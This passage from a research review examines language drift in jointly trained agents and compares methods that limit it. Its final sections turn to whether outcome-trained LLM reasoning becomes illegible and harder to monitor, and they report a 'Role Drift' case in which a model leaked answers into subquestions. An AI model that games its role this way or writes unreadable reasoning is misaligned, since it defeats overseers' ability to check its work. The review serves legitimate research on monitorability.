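If that's right, the process differs from the one in the button game, where the executor could gain by misreading a word only if the instructor misused it too. In MiniRTS the wrong unit can still win the battle, so the executor can gain by misreading an order even when the instructor writes correct English. The word's meaning then shifts toward whichever reading earns more reward.

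The pair would also probably end up with two words for spearmen and none for swordsmen, a case of pooling, rather than two words that had traded places. Nothing rewards the opposite mistake, so nothing pushes "spearman" towards meaning swordsmen. Pooling would hurt the pair against an army of spearmen, because swordsmen have the bonus there and the instructor could no longer ask for them.

The attack multipliers don't explain why spearmen would be stronger. A swordsman beats a spearman one to one, and each unit's multipliers against the five types of troops add up to 4. The advantage would have to come from something else, such as cost, health, or how the fixed set of bots plays. Jacob and colleagues offer the explanation as a hypothesis and didn't test it. They could have tested it by making swordsmen stronger and checking whether "spearman" then drifted towards them.

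The hypothesis does suggest how the variants might keep a word's meaning from drifting. In variant B, swordsmen can hurt dragons and spearmen can't, so an executor that answers "build swordman" with spearmen will lose games it ought to win. These losses counteract any reward it gained from the same habit under the original rules. However, if spearmen are stronger for a reason the variants don't change, such as their cost, part of the incentive to build them stays the same under every set of rules, and multitask training can't cancel it.

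### Nobody has repeated the experiment

No published study appears to have repeated the multitask experiment, in MiniRTS or in another game. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) cites it for the danger of training a speaker and a listener together, which it avoids by keeping the listener fixed.

A repeat could usefully add a condition in which three instructors share an executor and all play by the same rules. The equations for the button game predict that adding partners with the same task doesn't protect against drift. In MiniRTS, the number of instructors, the variety of rules and the amount of practice all increased together, and comparing results at equal total practice separates out only the effect of practice. Jacob and colleagues also didn't vary the number of rule sets, so it's unclear whether ten would reduce drift more than three.

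Their instructors also chose from the fixed list of 500 orders. An instructor that writes its own sentences can drift in many more ways, including into wording that no person would use. All the opponents were bots, and the same bots appeared in training and testing. Human opponents would probably have exploited weaknesses that the bots' five fixed strategies never exposed.

No person gave orders to the executors with multitask training either. Xu and colleagues did run such a test in MiniRTS, but none of their executors had multitask training. Thirty student volunteers typed whatever they liked and ranked four executors by how well each followed orders. The executor trained only to win came last, with an average rank of 2.8 against 2.3 for the best, but the students won about as many games with it as with the best one. So even when people gave the orders, the win rate was a poor guide to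 how well an executor followed them.

Gupta, Lanctot and Lazaridou (2021), in *Dynamic population-based meta-learning for multi-agent communication with natural language*, trained agents with a changing population of partners and also tested them with people. These agents coordinated better with people than agents trained with earlier methods. However, the researchers varied the partners rather than the tasks, and both games were referential, meaning that one player describes an item and the other has to pick it out.

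Large language models are the biggest gap in this research, because they now fill both the instructor and executor roles in many systems. *Semantically Aligned Task Decomposition in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used a pretrained language model as the instructor in MiniRTS, starting from the executor of Xu and colleagues, but it judged the result by win rate. *Role Drift*, a more recent paper from Harvard and MIT, describes a related failure in systems of language models that train together. One model was supposed to split a question into smaller ones for another model to solve, but after joint training it put the answer into the smaller questions. When the researchers held it to its role, 86% of the apparent gain from training disappeared. In principle, multitask training could help here too, with one solver shared among several question-splitters working on different kinds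 of problem, but nobody seems to have tried it.

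## What else keeps trained agents close to human language, and what does it cost?

Multitask training needs several tasks that push the executor toward different habits, and a designer may have only one task. Researchers have tried many other ways to reduce drift. Most of these experiments date from 2018 to 2020 and used small networks that had learned English from a single collection of captions or translations, so their scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do. The trade-offs they found are probably more relevant today, because almost every method either lowers reward or requires extra human data.

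### Measuring drift in a picture game

In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman propose a way to measure each of the three kinds of drift: structural (grammar), semantic (meaning) and pragmatic (what the agents read into the words). Their game uses 10,000 cartoon scenes of two children, Mike and Jenny, and each scene has about six human captions. A speaker sees two scenes and describes one. A listener sees both, reads the description and picks a scene. Both agents gain a point if the choice is right and lose a point if it's wrong.

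To measure structural drift, the researchers calculate a message's log probability under a language model that has no access to the scene. Scores closer to zero are better. A speaker trained only to write captions scored −8.6. After further training on reward with no protection against drift, the same speaker scored −442 and repeated words like "camping" over and over.

To measure semantic drift, such as one speaker starting to use "tree" for the ground, they use a model trained to caption scenes and calculate how probable the message is as a caption for its scene. They also count how many words the message shares with the human captions. The probability measure doesn't isolate meaning, because a garbled sentence is an improbable caption for any scene. The "camping" speaker scored −280 on it, against −7.7 for the captioner.

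Pragmatic drift is the hardest kind of drift to detect, and the researchers estimate it from the gap between a speaker's success with its own listener and its success with people. To see whether it can occur without other kinds of drift, they restricted a speaker to choosing among the human captions of the right scene, so that every message was fluent and true. When reward training changed only how the speaker ranked the captions, its own listener chose correctly 88% of the time and people 92%. When training also changed the vision networks of both agents, the listener's accuracy rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%. Once, the speaker sent "Mike has a hat" although Mike wore a hat in both scenes. The listener still picked the right scene, perhaps because the two agents had come to use the sentence to signal a yellow hat, or even the brightness of the image.

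The table compares several ways of training a speaker, on pairs of scenes that look alike. Each speaker trained alongside its own listener, and people made 400 choices for each speaker.

| How the speaker learned | Success with its own listener (%) | Success with people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only, no English | 98 | 50 |
| Captions only | 77 | 78 |
| Captions, then reward | 82 | 62 |
| Captions, then reward with a KL penalty | 79 | 69 |
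| Captions and reward together | 94 | 71 |
| Reward chooses among a frozen captioner's sentences | 83 | 86 |

People could do no better than guess with the speaker that did best with its own listener. Reward training also made the captioner worse for people in every row of the table except the last, even though it did better with its own listener.

*Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023) reports that most research on drift in human language relies on metrics such as a message's probability or its overlap with a reference text. These metrics, like tests with human listeners, evaluate the speaker. But in MiniRTS, the executor's interpretation of "swordman" drifted. Detecting that kind of drift requires a person to act as the speaker, or a table of messages against actions like the one for MiniRTS.

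### Freezing one of the agents

The surest way to keep an agent's habits from drifting is to stop training it. In the two-button game, the pair that drifted started with an executor that followed English 70% of the time and an instructor that did so 20% of the time. If training changes only the instructor, its use of English rises at a constant rate of 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 per unit of time and reaches 100% after 4 units. But the executor still presses the wrong button in 30% of rounds, so the pair's success rate can never exceed 70%. If both agents had been trained, they would have drifted to the swapped code and succeeded in every round.

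The freeze can be temporary. Joint training leads to English whenever the two probabilities add up to more than 1, so an executor at 0.7 can be unfrozen once the instructor has passed 0.3, which takes half a unit of time. But an executor that rejoins training just after that point loses much of its English before recovering. If the instructor is still below ½, the executor falls to $\tfrac{1}{2} + \sqrt{S_0 D_0}$ before rising again, where $S_0$ and $D_0$ are the common lean and the disagreement at the moment of unfreezing.

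| Instructor's English when the executor rejoins training | Lowest point of the executor's English | Total time to a perfect code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 0.56 | 5.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 4.6 |
| Never rejoins | 0.70 | Success stays at or below 0.7 |

Once the instructor has reached ½, it no longer pulls the executor away from English, so waiting much longer only wastes time. In a larger system, nobody can determine the threshold this directly, so it is safer to wait too long than too short a time.

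Lazaridou and her co-authors also tried a frozen listener in the picture game. They trained it on the human captions that best told the two scenes apart, then used it only to provide rewards. When the speakers played with people, the one with the KL penalty improved from 69% to 75%, the one that practised captions and the game together fell from 71% to 68%, and the best speaker barely changed (86% to 87%). Because a frozen listener stops learning, it can't develop private habits, but it also can't come to understand anything new.

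The last row of the table describes a different way of freezing, in which the captioning model never changes after it has learned from people. It proposes 20 sentences about the target scene, and a small extra network, trained on the reward, estimates which scene a listener would choose after reading each one. The speaker tends to send the sentence most likely to point to the right scene. People did about as well with this speaker (86%) as with a program that picked the most distinctive of the human captions (87%). The method depends on the captioner already proposing something suitable. A general language model that knows little about the situation might propose 20 useless sentences.

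### Rewarding fluency and checking against photographs

Lee and colleagues designed a game in which every message has a known correct meaning. One agent translates French into English, and a second translates that English into German. The shared reward is the log probability that the second agent gives to the correct German sentence. Each sentence also has a human English translation, so the researchers can measure how far the messages have drifted. They use BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's words and phrases match a human one.

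Both agents first learned from translated talks, then trained together on captions of photographs. Lee and colleagues tried adding two terms to the first agent's reward. For a message $m$, the full reward is

$$R = \log p(\text{German} \mid m) + \beta_1 \log p_{\text{LM}}(m) + \beta_2 \log p_{\text{G}}(\text{photo} \mid m)$$

The second term is the probability of the message under a language model, so it rewards fluent English. The third comes from a network that matches captions to photographs, and it rewards messages that identify the right picture. If only fluency were rewarded, the agents could send "democracy is a political system" to mean two elephants and a lion.

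| Training | English messages (BLEU) | Final German (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| First agent frozen | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Translation reward only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Plus photographs | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| Plus fluency | 23.6 | 27.7 |
| Plus fluency and photographs | 24.8 | 28.1 |

With the translation reward alone, the English score fell to less than half its starting value while the German improved. One trained model used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 development sentences where a person had written "child", although the two words had never been paired in its training data. Its partner often translated "punk" correctly as *Kind*.

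The fluency reward accounted for most of the improvement, and it worked better when the language model had learned from captions than from Wikipedia (25.1 against 21.6 on the English). Fluent text can still lose its meaning, however. Without photographs, the messages were slightly more probable as English but matched the human translations less well. Adding photographs produced a small but statistically significant improvement. No word-swapping like "punk" appeared when the fluency reward and photographs were used together.

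The two extra terms also improved the German, so staying close to English didn't reduce the agents' reward here. Lee and colleagues suggest that the constraints leave the agents a smaller and more stable set of messages to search. Freezing the first agent kept its English intact but left the German score 5.7 points below that of the best method. Somebody has to supply the photographs, and they can only anchor words for things that a camera can see, so they probably couldn't stop "defend" from turning into "retreat".

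### Penalising distance from the original model

A more general method is to penalise the agent for moving away from the model it was before reward training. The usual measure of distance is the *KL divergence*. If $P$ is the agent's current distribution over messages and $Q$ is the original one, then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_m P(m) \log \frac{P(m)}{Q(m)}$$

This is zero when the two distributions are equal and grows large when the agent often sends messages that the original model would almost never send.

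In the picture game, the penalty corrected the worst of the structural drift, raising the score from −442 to −11.8. It lowered success with the speaker's own listener from 82% to 79% and raised success with people from 62% to 69%, still below the 78% the captioner had achieved with people before any reward training.

The effect also depends on what $Q$ is and on which way round the two distributions go. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, point out that minimising the divergence above is the same as maximising

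$$H(P) + \sum_m P(m) \log Q(m)$$

where $H(P)$ is the entropy of $P$, which is highest when the agent spreads its choices widely. The second part is a fluency reward like Lee's. The first part encourages the agent to vary its messages, which can make drift worse. When Lu and colleagues tried this penalty in the translation game, with a caption-trained language model as $Q$, both the English and the German came out worse than with no protection. Dropping the entropy term improved both. If instead one puts the distributions the other way round and lets $Q$ be the human data, the penalty amounts to continued practice on human examples.

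*Regularized Conventions* (Jacob, Farina and Andreas, 2023) includes the penalty in the definition of a good code. Each player's score is its ordinary payoff minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence of its policy from a *default semantics*, which represents what speakers of the language generally expect the words to mean. The algorithm searches for a pair of policies that scores well, and it guarantees that each player's average policy ends up within a distance of roughly $1/\lambda$ of the default. A larger $\lambda$ therefore keeps the words closer to their usual meanings.

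In the two-button game, one can calculate how heavy the penalty has to be. Suppose that each agent follows English 90% of the time by default, and that a correct button is worth one point. The executor's best policy then satisfies

$$\ln\frac{\theta_E}{1-\theta_E} = \ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} + \frac{2\theta_I - 1}{\lambda}$$

and the instructor's satisfies the same equation with the roles exchanged. The first term on the right pulls the executor towards English whatever its partner does, and the second pulls it towards its partner's habits. If $\lambda$ is below about 0.18, the swapped code survives as a second stable solution. Above that, only the English solution remains, and at first it costs almost nothing. With $\lambda = 0.2$ the pair succeeds 99.8% of the time. With $\lambda = 2$ it succeeds only 87% of the time, not much better than the 82% it would achieve with its default habits.

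However, the penalty keeps agents close to their default language, which may not be English. The instructor in the drifting pair starts out misusing the words 80% of the time. A heavy penalty would preserve that misuse, and a very light one would let the pair drift as before.

Jacob, Farina and Andreas modelled how people understand each other and tested the model on human judgements instead of on agents in training. People usually take "some of the cookies" to mean "not all of them", though the literal meaning allows all, and the model does too. Across four small reference games, its predictions had a correlation of 0.960 with human judgements, compared with 0.951 for the standard model of this kind of reasoning. On about 47,000 descriptions of colours, it identified the intended colour 83.6% of the time, compared with 83.3% for a listener that took every description literally. These gains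 are small. The evidence supports the idea that human speakers balance success against default meanings, but it doesn't show that the method would prevent drift over a long training run.

### Continuing to practise on human data

Another approach is to keep training the agents on human examples while they play for reward. Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, tested different orders and schedules for the two kinds of training. They judged each listener by how well it understood an expert speaker of the target language, a form of cross-pairing.

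They found that agents should learn from examples before they play. In a small game with ten words for ten values of one property, the researchers supplied examples for only some of the words. Agents that learned these first then matched the remaining words to the remaining values during play, because reusing a value would have lost them points. Agents that played first invented a working code of their own. The later examples corrected only the words they covered, so two words could end up with the same value. In a larger game, even agents that began with invented languages with exactly the right structure needed three times as many examples as agents that started with the examples.

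In a game with photographs and English captions, the listener had to find the right picture among ten. Agents that learned from the captions first and then only played did much worse than agents that alternated between captions and play. Each block of play usually made the listener worse at understanding the expert, but the next block of captions more than made up for the loss. Lowe and colleagues describe play as a regulariser, meaning that it rules out languages that fit the examples but don't work in the game. Freezing the speaker during some of the play helped slightly, but the differences between the alternating schedules were small.

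In the translation game, Lu and colleagues added the loss on human translations to the loss from play, using different weights. Their agents started with somewhat better English than Lee's, so the scores are not directly comparable. The last row gives the scores for their own method, seeded iterated learning.

| Training | English messages (BLEU) | Final German (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 29.4 | 15.7 |
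| First agent frozen | 29.4 | 22.0 |
| Translation reward only | 14.5 | 27.1 |
| Human data at weight 0.1 | 19.2 | 27.4 |
| Human data at weight 1 | 29.7 | 27.4 |
| Human data at weight 5 | 30.8 | 24.6 |
| Seeded iterated learning | 29.4 | 28.3 |

Human data at weight 1 kept the English intact without lowering the German score compared with unprotected training. At weight 5, the German score was about 2.5 points lower. Lu and colleagues took each method's scores from the point in training where its German was best, so these scores don't show a problem they found when they trained for longer.

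In *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, the same group reports that when agents trained on human data and reward together, their English always collapsed suddenly after about 150,000 steps. Putting more weight on the human data only postponed the collapse, and it lowered the German score. At about the time of the collapse, the two losses began to push the first agent's parameters in opposite directions. The human data came from translated talks and the game used photo captions, so one plausible explanation is that the agent could no longer satisfy both. The researchers say they don't know how the conflict would trigger the drift.

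### Students that copy a briefly trained teacher

Seeded iterated learning needs no human data after the start. The name comes from models of how languages evolve, in which each generation learns from a limited sample of what the previous one said. Regular patterns survive because a learner can pick them up from a few examples, while irregular ones tend to disappear.

The method begins with a *student* that has learned from human text. Each round goes as follows:

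1. The student's parameters become the starting point for a *teacher*, which trains on the shared reward with its partner for a limited time (4,000 steps in the translation game).
2. The teacher writes the messages that it considers most probable for a range of situations.
3. The student learns to imitate those messages for a much shorter time (200 steps), and the receiving agent then adjusts to the student (300 steps).

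The next round starts from the improved student. The imitation phase is short, so the student doesn't have time to memorise the teacher's oddities. In most rounds, the student's messages were more probable as English than the teacher's.

In the translation game, this method matched the original English score and produced the best German in Lu's comparison. But when the researchers stopped it after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued with ordinary joint training, the English score dropped at once while the German kept improving. Twenty-two people compared pairs of English messages. When they could see the French, they preferred messages from seeded iterated learning to those from unprotected training 88% of the time, and to those from practice on human data 63% of the time, though the second preference could be due to chance.

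No part of a round compares the agents' language with human usage, so the method presumably depends on a good start. In the two-button game, a teacher that writes "push red" for a triangle 90% of the time would always give the student "push red" to copy, because that is its most probable message. This moves the student towards perfect English. If the teacher used the English instruction only 20% of the time, it would always write the wrong one, and the student would learn the swapped code faster than by playing the game. Regularity doesn't help here, since the swapped code is exactly as regular as English.

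The method also left agents somewhat worse at modelling real human sentences than agents that had kept practising on human data. The later paper therefore combines the two methods by adding human examples to the teacher's training, while the student only imitates the teacher. This combination avoided the late collapse, achieved the best English score of all the methods tested, and narrowed but did not close the gap in modelling human sentences. Training was unstable when human examples were instead mixed into what the student copies, perhaps because the student then has to learn two styles at once.

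### Several partners

Agarwal, Gurumurthy and colleagues (2018), in *Community Regularization of Visually-Grounded Dialog*, observe that people talk to many others and would find it very inefficient to keep a private language for each. Their agents talk about a photograph. One agent has read a caption but can't see the photograph, and asks ten questions. The other can see it and answers. The agents are rewarded for how much each exchange improves the questioner's estimate of what the photograph looks like.

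A single pair that trained on this reward produced exchanges such as "do you recognize the guy and age is the adult?", with the answer "you couldn't be late teens, his". Agarwal and colleagues then gave one questioner three answerers, or one answerer three questioners, and chose a partner at random for each batch of pictures. All the agents had first learned from human dialogues. Sixty-one people ranked the resulting conversations from 1 (best) to 4, with these averages:

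| | Human data only | One pair | One questioner, three answerers | Three questioners, one answerer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of questions | 1.97 | 3.57 | 2.20 | 2.24 |
| Grammar of questions | 2.16 | 3.67 | 2.24 | 1.91 |
| Relevance of answers | 2.09 | 3.77 | 2.28 | 1.84 |
| Grammar of answers | 2.20 | 3.75 | 2.05 | 1.98 |

The single pair came last by a wide margin on every measure, and the agents with several partners did about as well as agents trained only on human data. They also kept most of the benefit of reward training, since their estimates of the picture held steady over ten rounds, while those of the agents trained only on human data got worse.

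This seems to conflict with the colour-naming experiment, in which extra listeners didn't reduce drift, and with the two-button equations, in which partners with the same task offer no protection. The difference may partly be because the volunteers judged grammar and relevance, while the colour experiment measured shifts in the meaning of single words that remained good English. Learning speed could also play a part. When three agents take turns with one partner, each trains on a third of the batches and changes more slowly. In the two-button game, the slower learner has more influence over the code, and here the slower learners had all started with English habits. Agarwal and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

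Lowe and colleagues used a population differently, training 50 agents separately from different random starts and then training a single new agent to imitate all of them. The 50 agents have different private quirks, so imitating them all should average many of the quirks away. The new agent understood English captions better than an agent from an ordinary run, and a majority vote among all 50 did better still. The obvious drawback is having to train 50 agents to get one.

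### Teaching a defined language throughout training

More recent work on agents that move and act has returned to practising on examples. In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025) teach their agents a small language, predefined by people, throughout training. In one task, four agents hunt two prey on a grid, and each can see only the squares around it. A hand-written program, which the researchers call an oracle, turns any observation into a correct description, such as one that says a prey is to the north. While the agents learn to hunt, they also learn to produce the oracle's description of what they see and to match descriptions with the right observations.

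On five tasks, these agents sent only 1.19 symbols per message on average and ended up doing better than agents that invented their own messages. Some of the benefit did not come from communication. Agents that learned the language but couldn't send messages still did better than agents that neither learned it nor sent messages, which suggests that learning to describe their surroundings helped them represent those surroundings.

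Toquebiau and colleagues also tested teams of four agents drawn from as many as four separate training runs, with each kind of team playing 25,000 games. As teams drew on more runs, those with invented codes lost much of their success, while those that shared the defined language lost only a moderate amount and did better at every level of mixing. When the researchers typed in directions, the agents became more likely to move the way the message indicated, though the effect of "west" was less clear because those agents already tended to go left.

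The language stays stable because the oracle always gives the right description. Such an oracle is practical to write when a few words for positions and colours cover everything the agents need to say, but much harder to write for a strategy game or an open-ended conversation. Systems built from large language models can use another model to judge whether the actions matched the plan, as *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* does after the fact. Using the judge's score as a training reward would take less work than writing an oracle, but the agents might learn wording that scores well and misleads people.

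## Does the written reasoning of language models drift in the same way?

Many language models now write out their working, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers commonly train them by *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a program checks the final answer and the model earns a point if it is right. Write $x$ for the question, $z$ for the reasoning and $y$ for the answer. The probability that the model gives a particular answer is

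$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{z} \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x, z)$$

This is the formula for a latent language policy, with the reasoning $z$ in place of the instruction and the answer $y$ in place of the action. The reward depends only on $y$, so it doesn't require the words in $z$ to keep their usual meanings.

The parallel is incomplete because the same model writes the reasoning and uses it. Both abilities depend on one set of parameters, so a single training step can change both, and there is no separate partner to freeze. The model can see the question when it answers, so it might succeed without using its reasoning. It can also draw on the internal computations it carried out while writing, whereas the executor in MiniRTS received only the text of the order.

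### Three theorems about drift

Sullivan and Koller define a model's drift as its average KL divergence from human language:

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[ D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(z,y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(z,y \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

$P$ is the probability that people would respond to question $x$ with reasoning $z$ and answer $y$. Nobody can compute it, but the proofs assume only that it exists and gives every possible text a nonzero probability.

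Because human language comes first in the formula, the divergence is large when the model almost never writes something that people often write. Suppose people explain a certain sum in one of two wordings, each half the time. A model that uses one wording 99.9% of the time and the other 0.1% has a drift of 2.76, although everything it writes is good English. If the model instead uses each wording 40% of the time and writes nonsense the other 20%, its drift is only 0.22. Under this definition, losing variety therefore increases drift much more than adding some nonsense does.

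According to Theorem 1, training on outcomes permits unlimited drift. The proof blends the starting model with one that always responds to each question with the reasoning people would be least likely to write, followed by the right answer. As the second model gets more weight, the reward never falls, and the drift grows without limit because every other text becomes vanishingly rare. But the drift would also grow without limit if the strange reasoning were replaced with any other, including the clearest explanation anyone could write.

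The theorem also counts any sequence of models as a training run if the reward never falls. So it shows that the reward doesn't rule out drift, but not that a real training algorithm would produce it. Sullivan and Koller likewise write that this kind of training gives drift a chance to arise but does not in itself cause it.

Theorem 2 covers supervised training, in which the model learns to predict a fixed set of examples that include the reasoning. The training loss becomes very large if the model gives any of these examples an extremely low probability. As long as the loss stays at or below its starting value, drift can't exceed a fixed limit. The limit depends on how far the examples are from human language, and it may be enormous. A model trained on examples full of jargon will pick up the jargon, and a given supervised run may well drift further than a given run trained on rewards.

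Theorem 3, the most ambitious, states that for any cap on drift, some higher cap allows a higher reward. The best possible model always gives the most probable correct answer. People sometimes give other answers, so a model that never does is infinitely far from human language by the definition of drift. The best model under a cap therefore earns less than the best possible model, and blending in a little of the best possible model raises its reward. The blend must exceed the cap, because the capped model was already the best within it.

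Sullivan and Koller concede that the extra divergence can come entirely from the answers. Suppose people reason soundly about a question but give the wrong final answer 10% of the time, and a model writes the same reasoning. If the model gives a wrong answer 1% of the time, its drift is 0.14. At 0.1% the drift is 0.37, and at one in a million it is 1.06. Raising the cap always improves accuracy, as the theorem requires, but raising it from 0.37 to 1.06 improves accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point and doesn't change the reasoning.

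Their reply is that if people mostly reason wrongly about a harder problem, a model that copied human reasoning and still answered correctly would have to be using the words in some non-human way. That seems right, but the model could also write correct reasoning in plain English that people could follow, though they would rarely come up with it. This is also drift under the definition.

So the theorem gives little support to the paper's conclusion that developers can't make reasoning easier to monitor at the frontier without losing performance. The conclusion may be true, but it depends on how much reward a model loses in practice by keeping its reasoning readable, which the theorem doesn't specify and the experiments don't test.

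### Guessing the answer from part of the reasoning

Sullivan and Koller compared the two kinds of training on three small base models (models that have learned only to predict text): Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. They trained each model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems, either with rewards for right answers or on human-written solutions. They ran each combination with five random seeds, for a total of 30 runs.

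To measure how readable the results were, they cut each piece of reasoning at ten points, from nothing up to 90% of its length. Three other small, instruction-trained models then guessed the writer's final answer, whether or not it was correct, from the partial reasoning without seeing the question. In a further test, the readers were the other four runs of the same model with the same kind of training.

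The table gives the share of problems each model solved and the difference in readability, added up over the cut points. A negative difference means the reasoning was harder to follow after training on rewards than after supervised training.

| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved before training (%) | 8 | 3 | 61 |
| Solved after training on rewards (%) | 23 | 12 | 79 |
| Solved after supervised training (%) | 32 | 24 | 63 |
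| Readability difference, outside readers | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| The same, with runs matched for accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Readability difference, readers from sister runs | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |
| The same, with runs matched for accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | 0.39 |

Training on rewards made Llama's and Gemma's reasoning harder to follow but made almost no difference to Qwen's. The gap remained after matching for accuracy, which matters because a model that makes more mistakes is harder to predict.

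Some of the samples look like semantic drift on a small scale. In one problem, John takes his new dog to a groomer who charges $100. The reward-trained Llama wrote that the dog cost $100, took off the discount, and gave the result as the cost of the grooming. The reward-trained Gemma wrote that a girl with 50 friends has 100, but still reached the right total for her and her classmate. These cases are mild, and a person can easily work them out.

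The models used their written reasoning, whereas some robot planners produce messages that go unused. When the researchers replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning of similar length about a different problem, the probability of its original answer fell by about 0.6 for the reward-trained Llama, 0.4 for Gemma and 0.9 for Qwen.

But the readability score depends on more than meaning. A text that gives the decisive calculation only at the end will score lower than one that gives it early, even if both are in perfect English. The readers may also have seen solutions in the GSM8K style during training, which would make the supervised models' writing more familiar to them.

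Sullivan and Koller conclude from the sister-run test that each reward-trained Llama and Gemma drifted in its own direction. This is expected when many codes would earn the same reward, but the test is weaker than the cross-pairing experiment with ten pairs because it doesn't compare how well a model reads its own partial reasoning with how well its sisters read it. Some of the gap may also arise because the supervised runs all learned from the same human solutions and so would probably understand one another well anyway.

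### Tasks that are new to the model

According to Sullivan and Koller, Qwen was different because it could already do most of the task. After answering, the base models tended to make up another question and solve that too, and the scoring program read only the last answer. Qwen's last answer was right 20% of the time, but in another 41% of cases its first answer was right and a later one replaced it. It could therefore get about two thirds of its improvement just by learning to stop after its first answer. Llama and Gemma solved almost nothing at first and had to learn something new.

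They hypothesise that drift is a by-product of discovering new behaviour. When the model has to find a new way of solving problems and nothing constrains its wording, the new way may come with new uses of words. Gemma drifted less than Llama, although the task was harder for Gemma. They attribute this to how rarely Gemma succeeded, since a model that is almost never right gets little reward to learn from and so changes little.

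This evidence comes from one dataset and a single model that already knew the task. Qwen may differ from the other two models in many other ways. Giving the same model an easy task and a hard one would be a better test.

Evidence also suggests that reinforcement learning tends to keep a model close to where it started. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and using software tools, and a robot model on picking up a can. They used either supervised examples or a reward for success, with no KL penalty. At the same level of skill on the new task, the reward-trained models kept much more of their earlier abilities than the models trained on examples.

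How much a model forgot depended on its KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task. This divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification test and 71% in the language models. Reinforcement learning changed the models less because they practised on their own outputs, which they were already fairly likely to write. Supervised training uses text from elsewhere, which can move the model far from the original.

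In a simplified setting, Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy gradient training ends at the always-successful model with the smallest KL divergence from the starting one. The core of the proof is that if you take everything a model writes and throw away the failures, the remaining mixture is the closest always-successful distribution to the original.

This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, which is about where a model could end up, not where training takes it. It also fits the idea that new tasks cause drift. Suppose a model writes ordinary reasoning 99.9% of the time and odd reasoning 0.1% of the time. On an easy task, both kinds succeed half the time, so throwing away the failures leaves the proportions unchanged. On a hard task, ordinary reasoning might succeed once in 100,000 attempts and odd reasoning once in 100. Then about half of the successful texts are odd, and so is about half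 of what the trained model writes, even though it is as close to its starting point as a successful model can be.

Those success rates are invented, and whether odd reasoning works better on hard problems has to be tested. Shenfeld and colleagues measured forgetting with standard benchmarks rather than by reading the models' reasoning, and they say the pattern at frontier scale is unknown.

### Reasoning in larger models

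The best-documented large case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes. The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI trained it directly from a base model, rewarding it for right answers in mathematics, coding and logic and for putting its reasoning in a set format. Its score on a competition for high-school mathematicians rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

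The company used a KL penalty, but every 400 steps it replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model being trained. Over 10,400 steps, such a penalty limits how fast the model changes but does little to limit its total drift from the original model.

Switching languages isn't clearly drift in this report's sense, because bilingual people do it too and each word keeps its meaning. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) traced the switching to the stage of training on verifiable rewards and found more of it on harder questions. On 500 mathematics problems, models that could mix English and Chinese were significantly more accurate than the same models restricted to one language. This is some evidence that unusual writing can help with hard problems.

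For the final version of R1, DeepSeek-AI added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, this reward kept language consistency stable, whereas consistency gradually declined without it. Performance with the reward was about the same in mathematics and slightly lower in coding.

Sullivan and Koller treat the loss as support for Theorem 3, but it was small. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites another small model whose language consistency fell to zero when it was rewarded only for accuracy, and recovered with no loss of accuracy once the reward included consistency. However, these consistency rewards only measure which language the words belong to, so the sentence about the $100 dog would get a full score.

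More capable models do produce stranger text. Sullivan and Koller quote a fragment of GPT-5's internal reasoning, from an evaluation by the testing organisation METR, that includes lines such as "Ear illusions." They also cite a 2025 study by Jose, who found illegible passages inside otherwise valid reasoning from frontier models. Removing those passages made the models' answers considerably worse, which suggests that the models were using them. But this doesn't show what the passages meant, or whether they meant anything that could be put into words. They may have just given the models more room to compute.

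Reasoning can also be hard to follow because it leaves steps out. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models and had two much smaller models continue from partial versions. Reasoning from more accurate models tended to help the smaller ones less (correlation −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model, but its reasoning ranked eleventh for how much it helped the smaller models.

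The trend is loose, since Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which wrote much more, were also near the top for accuracy and came first and third for helpfulness. The comparison covers finished models that differ in many ways, so it can't show that reasoning became less readable during training. It does show that training for correct answers doesn't reliably produce reasoning a weaker reader can use. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by having another model work out the answer from the reasoning alone.

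### Adding other readers

If a model's reasoning drifts because only that model has to read it, one remedy is to have other models read it during training, perhaps several different ones. Two experiments have tried something similar.

In *Tandem Training for Language Models*, West, Anderson and colleagues (2025) had a stronger model take turns writing with a weaker, frozen one. A coin toss decided which model wrote each word, and training reinforced only the texts that ended in the right answer. The stronger model therefore did better if the weaker one could continue its text.

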